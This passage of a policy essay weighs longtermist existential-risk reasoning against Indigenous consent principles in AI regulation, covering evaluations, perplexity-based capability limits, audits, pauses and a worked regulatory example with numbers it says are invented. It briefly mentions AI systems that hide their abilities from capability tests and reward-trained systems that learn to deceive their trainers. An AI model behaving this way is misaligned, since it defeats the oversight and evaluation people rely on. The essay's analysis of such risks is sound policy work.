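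Some passages come close to addressing loss of control. Gray and colleagues recommend using generative AI only as a tool, never as a substitute for human judgement, which would help against a slow loss of control. In PolCommTech's *Indigenous Governance, Digital Sovereignty and AI Policy* (2026), Jonathan Dewar, who heads the First Nations Information Governance Centre, discusses OCAP at a time when AI is starting to blur the line between a tool and a decision-maker. Taiuru, by contrast, compares AI to a gun, which is dangerous only when a human pulls the trigger. People who fear loss of control think that a sufficiently capable system could cause harm without a human directing it to.

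Most of the documents are about data, so they may omit extinction because it is outside their subject rather than because Indigenous people don't care about it. They also respond to harm that Indigenous people have already suffered. But the documents are not evidence that Indigenous people support or oppose measures against existential risk.

### Evaluations, audits, thresholds and pauses

Capability evaluations test what a system can do, such as break into a computer network or carry out AI research alone. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes them from tests of whether a system is inclined to use its abilities for harm. Success on a capability test proves that the system has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the system may have hidden what it can do.

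Under a threshold rule, a developer must act, for example by tightening security or stopping, once a test or other measurement reaches a set level. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a version for the whole industry. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

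They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20. If it improves to 1 in 10, its perplexity falls to 10. Companies would therefore limit ability by agreeing not to go below a minimum perplexity.

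Perplexity is a single number that anyone with the model and the text can check, but it's an odd measure of human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that fairly small models already beat people at this task, years before models could do most people's jobs.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. This can make a model much better at tasks without improving its text prediction. A perplexity limit could therefore do more harm than good, since a system trained for rewards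 may learn to deceive whoever gives them. Kaplan works for a competitor, but that doesn't weaken his objection.

Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. American export controls on computers had the same problem in the 1990s.

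Outside audits are supposed to check that companies do what they promise. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadlines implement a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors will start work before they know what minimum to check for. Auditors also need to see the evidence and be able to publish it. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's internal data but couldn't publish much of the best evidence.

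A pause is the bluntest of the four measures. It requires a way to tell who is still training models, but not a precise estimate of a model's ability.

The table gives a rough assessment of which harms each measure would catch if it worked as intended.

| Measure | Loss of control | Use of a people's data without consent | Use of its land or water without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Often, unless the AI hides its abilities | No | No |
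| Outside audits | Partly | Only if the standards cover it | Only if the standards cover it |
| Limits on capability | Yes, with a sound yardstick | No | No |
| A pause on stronger systems | Delays it | Delays some of it | Delays some of it |
| CARE and OCAP | No | Yes | No |
| Consent along the whole supply chain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indigenous seats on bodies that review risks | Depends on their powers | Probably | Probably |

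None of these measures deals well with an authoritarian leader who has an obedient AI. The AI might pass every test of whether it follows instructions, and the leader could direct the auditors.

### One application, two tests

Suppose a developer asks a regulator for permission to train a system that could take over AI research. The case is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. The first test is the longtermist one, which asks how the decision would change the odds of existential catastrophe. The regulator has three options:

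- **Approve now.** There is a 4 per cent chance of losing control of the system at once. If that doesn't happen, the system's safety research cuts the danger from later AI from 10 per cent to 6. The overall risk is 1 − (0.96 × 0.94), or 9.8 per cent.
- **Refuse.** A rival builds a similar system and does no useful safety research with it. The overall risk is 10 per cent.
- **Require a year of tests first.** The tests halve the immediate danger to 2 per cent, which would make the overall risk 7.9 per cent. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival gets there first, with a risk of 10 per cent. The average is 8.3 per cent.

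The regulator should therefore make the developer wait. Compared with approving now, waiting cuts the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, which is worth roughly 1.5 trillion lives on the cautious longtermist count. The choice between approving now and refusing is much closer, because a rise in the immediate danger from 4 to 5 per cent is enough to make refusal better than approval, and nobody can measure such a risk that finely.

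The second test is reconstructed from Whyte's work on consent, Watene's work on obligations to descendants, and the rules for removing chiefs in Parker's text of the Great Law. No Indigenous body has proposed it for AI. It has four questions.

**Who must consent?** Peoples can each allow or refuse the project's use of their own land, water or data. Nobody can ask the billions of other people at risk, so the nearest substitute for their consent is probably a joint decision by many elected governments.

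**What would descendants inherit?** If AI did nearly all AI research for 30 years, the last people able to check its work might retire without successors. A field of knowledge can die out the way a language does. The regulator could require the developer to keep paying human researchers to reproduce and understand the system's results, even though this would look wasteful.

**Irreversible harm.** A developer can delete its own copies of an AI model, but not copies that others have stolen or downloaded after its release. The 2024 preprint discusses *utu*, a Māori principle of reciprocity that requires people who harm the environment to restore balance. It acknowledges that this is difficult with AI, whose effects are hard to predict. Human extinction would make it impossible, because nobody would be left to restore balance. A duty to repair harm is therefore also a reason to avoid irreparable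 harm, even without counting future lives.

**Who can remove those in charge?** In Parker's text, the women who can remove a chief don't owe their position to him. The equivalent for AI would be an outside body that could warn the developer and then take away its control of the system. A board that shares in the profits would be a poor choice, as would an auditor whom the developer hires and can replace. This question also covers the authoritarian leader, whom the first test might miss if the regulator looked only at how the AI behaves.

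On the second test, the regulator would reject the application as it stands but could approve a later one that met these conditions. Meeting them might take three years. If the rival then had a 60 per cent chance of getting there first, the overall risk would be 9.2 per cent, still lower than the 9.8 per cent from approving now. Waiting remains the lower-risk choice until the rival's chance passes about 89 per cent. But these figures depend on the developer using the time to halve the immediate danger, and if the tests achieve nothing, waiting only gives the rival a better chance of getting there first.

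So the tests can give the same result for different reasons. They can also give different results. For example, if one people refuses to let the project use its river, no other site will do, and waiting makes nobody safer, the first test favours going ahead and the second doesn't. The second test can also favour a project that the first doesn't, if everyone alive agrees to it because it promises to cure ageing and only the odds show how reckless it is.

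### Can the two be combined?

The most obvious way to combine the two approaches is to treat consent as a constraint. The regulator first rules out every option that takes a people's land or data without its consent, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value. Greaves and MacAskill already accept near-absolute prohibitions on atrocities, so this would add one more prohibition to a framework that allows them.

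If respecting a refusal raised the risk of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss would be 100 million lives on the cautious count, so a longtermist would want an exception for emergencies. But an exception for any project expected to save, for example, a million lives would defeat the rule, because with 10^24 future lives at stake, a frontier developer could claim that almost any of its projects qualified. Defining the exception by probability would be safer. A regulator might override a refusal only if an independent body found that respecting it would raise the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but a developer would find it much harder to meet just by assuming more future lives.

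A second way is to require approval from two separate bodies. One would judge the danger, and the other would judge consent, reversibility and accountability. A developer would need both approvals to start training, but either body could order it to stop, so a dangerous system couldn't keep running just because the two disagreed. The Indigenous decision-makers that Miole and Park demand could easily sit on the second body, and perhaps on the first as well.

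Someone unsure which approach is right could also use a "moral parliament", which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord develop in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. The longtermists would probably care most about frontier training and the relational delegates about land, data and self-government, so they could trade votes. They might have little to trade over the river, because both sides care intensely about that decision.

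The main objection to combining the two approaches is that they have no common scale. Someone would have to decide how many expected lives a broken treaty is worth. 10^24 future lives would outweigh any ordinary number, but if no number is large enough, keeping the treaty always takes priority. Taiuru objected to treating two Indigenous principles as equivalent units, and he would presumably object more strongly to converting either of them into expected lives.

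A constraint or a pair of approvals avoids the conversion, since each body only has to decide yes or no. Courts do much the same when they strike down a profitable policy because it violates a right, without assigning the right a monetary value. If the two bodies disagree, the developer can't train the system when it needs both approvals first, but the training goes ahead when critics have to prove their case before anyone can stop it.
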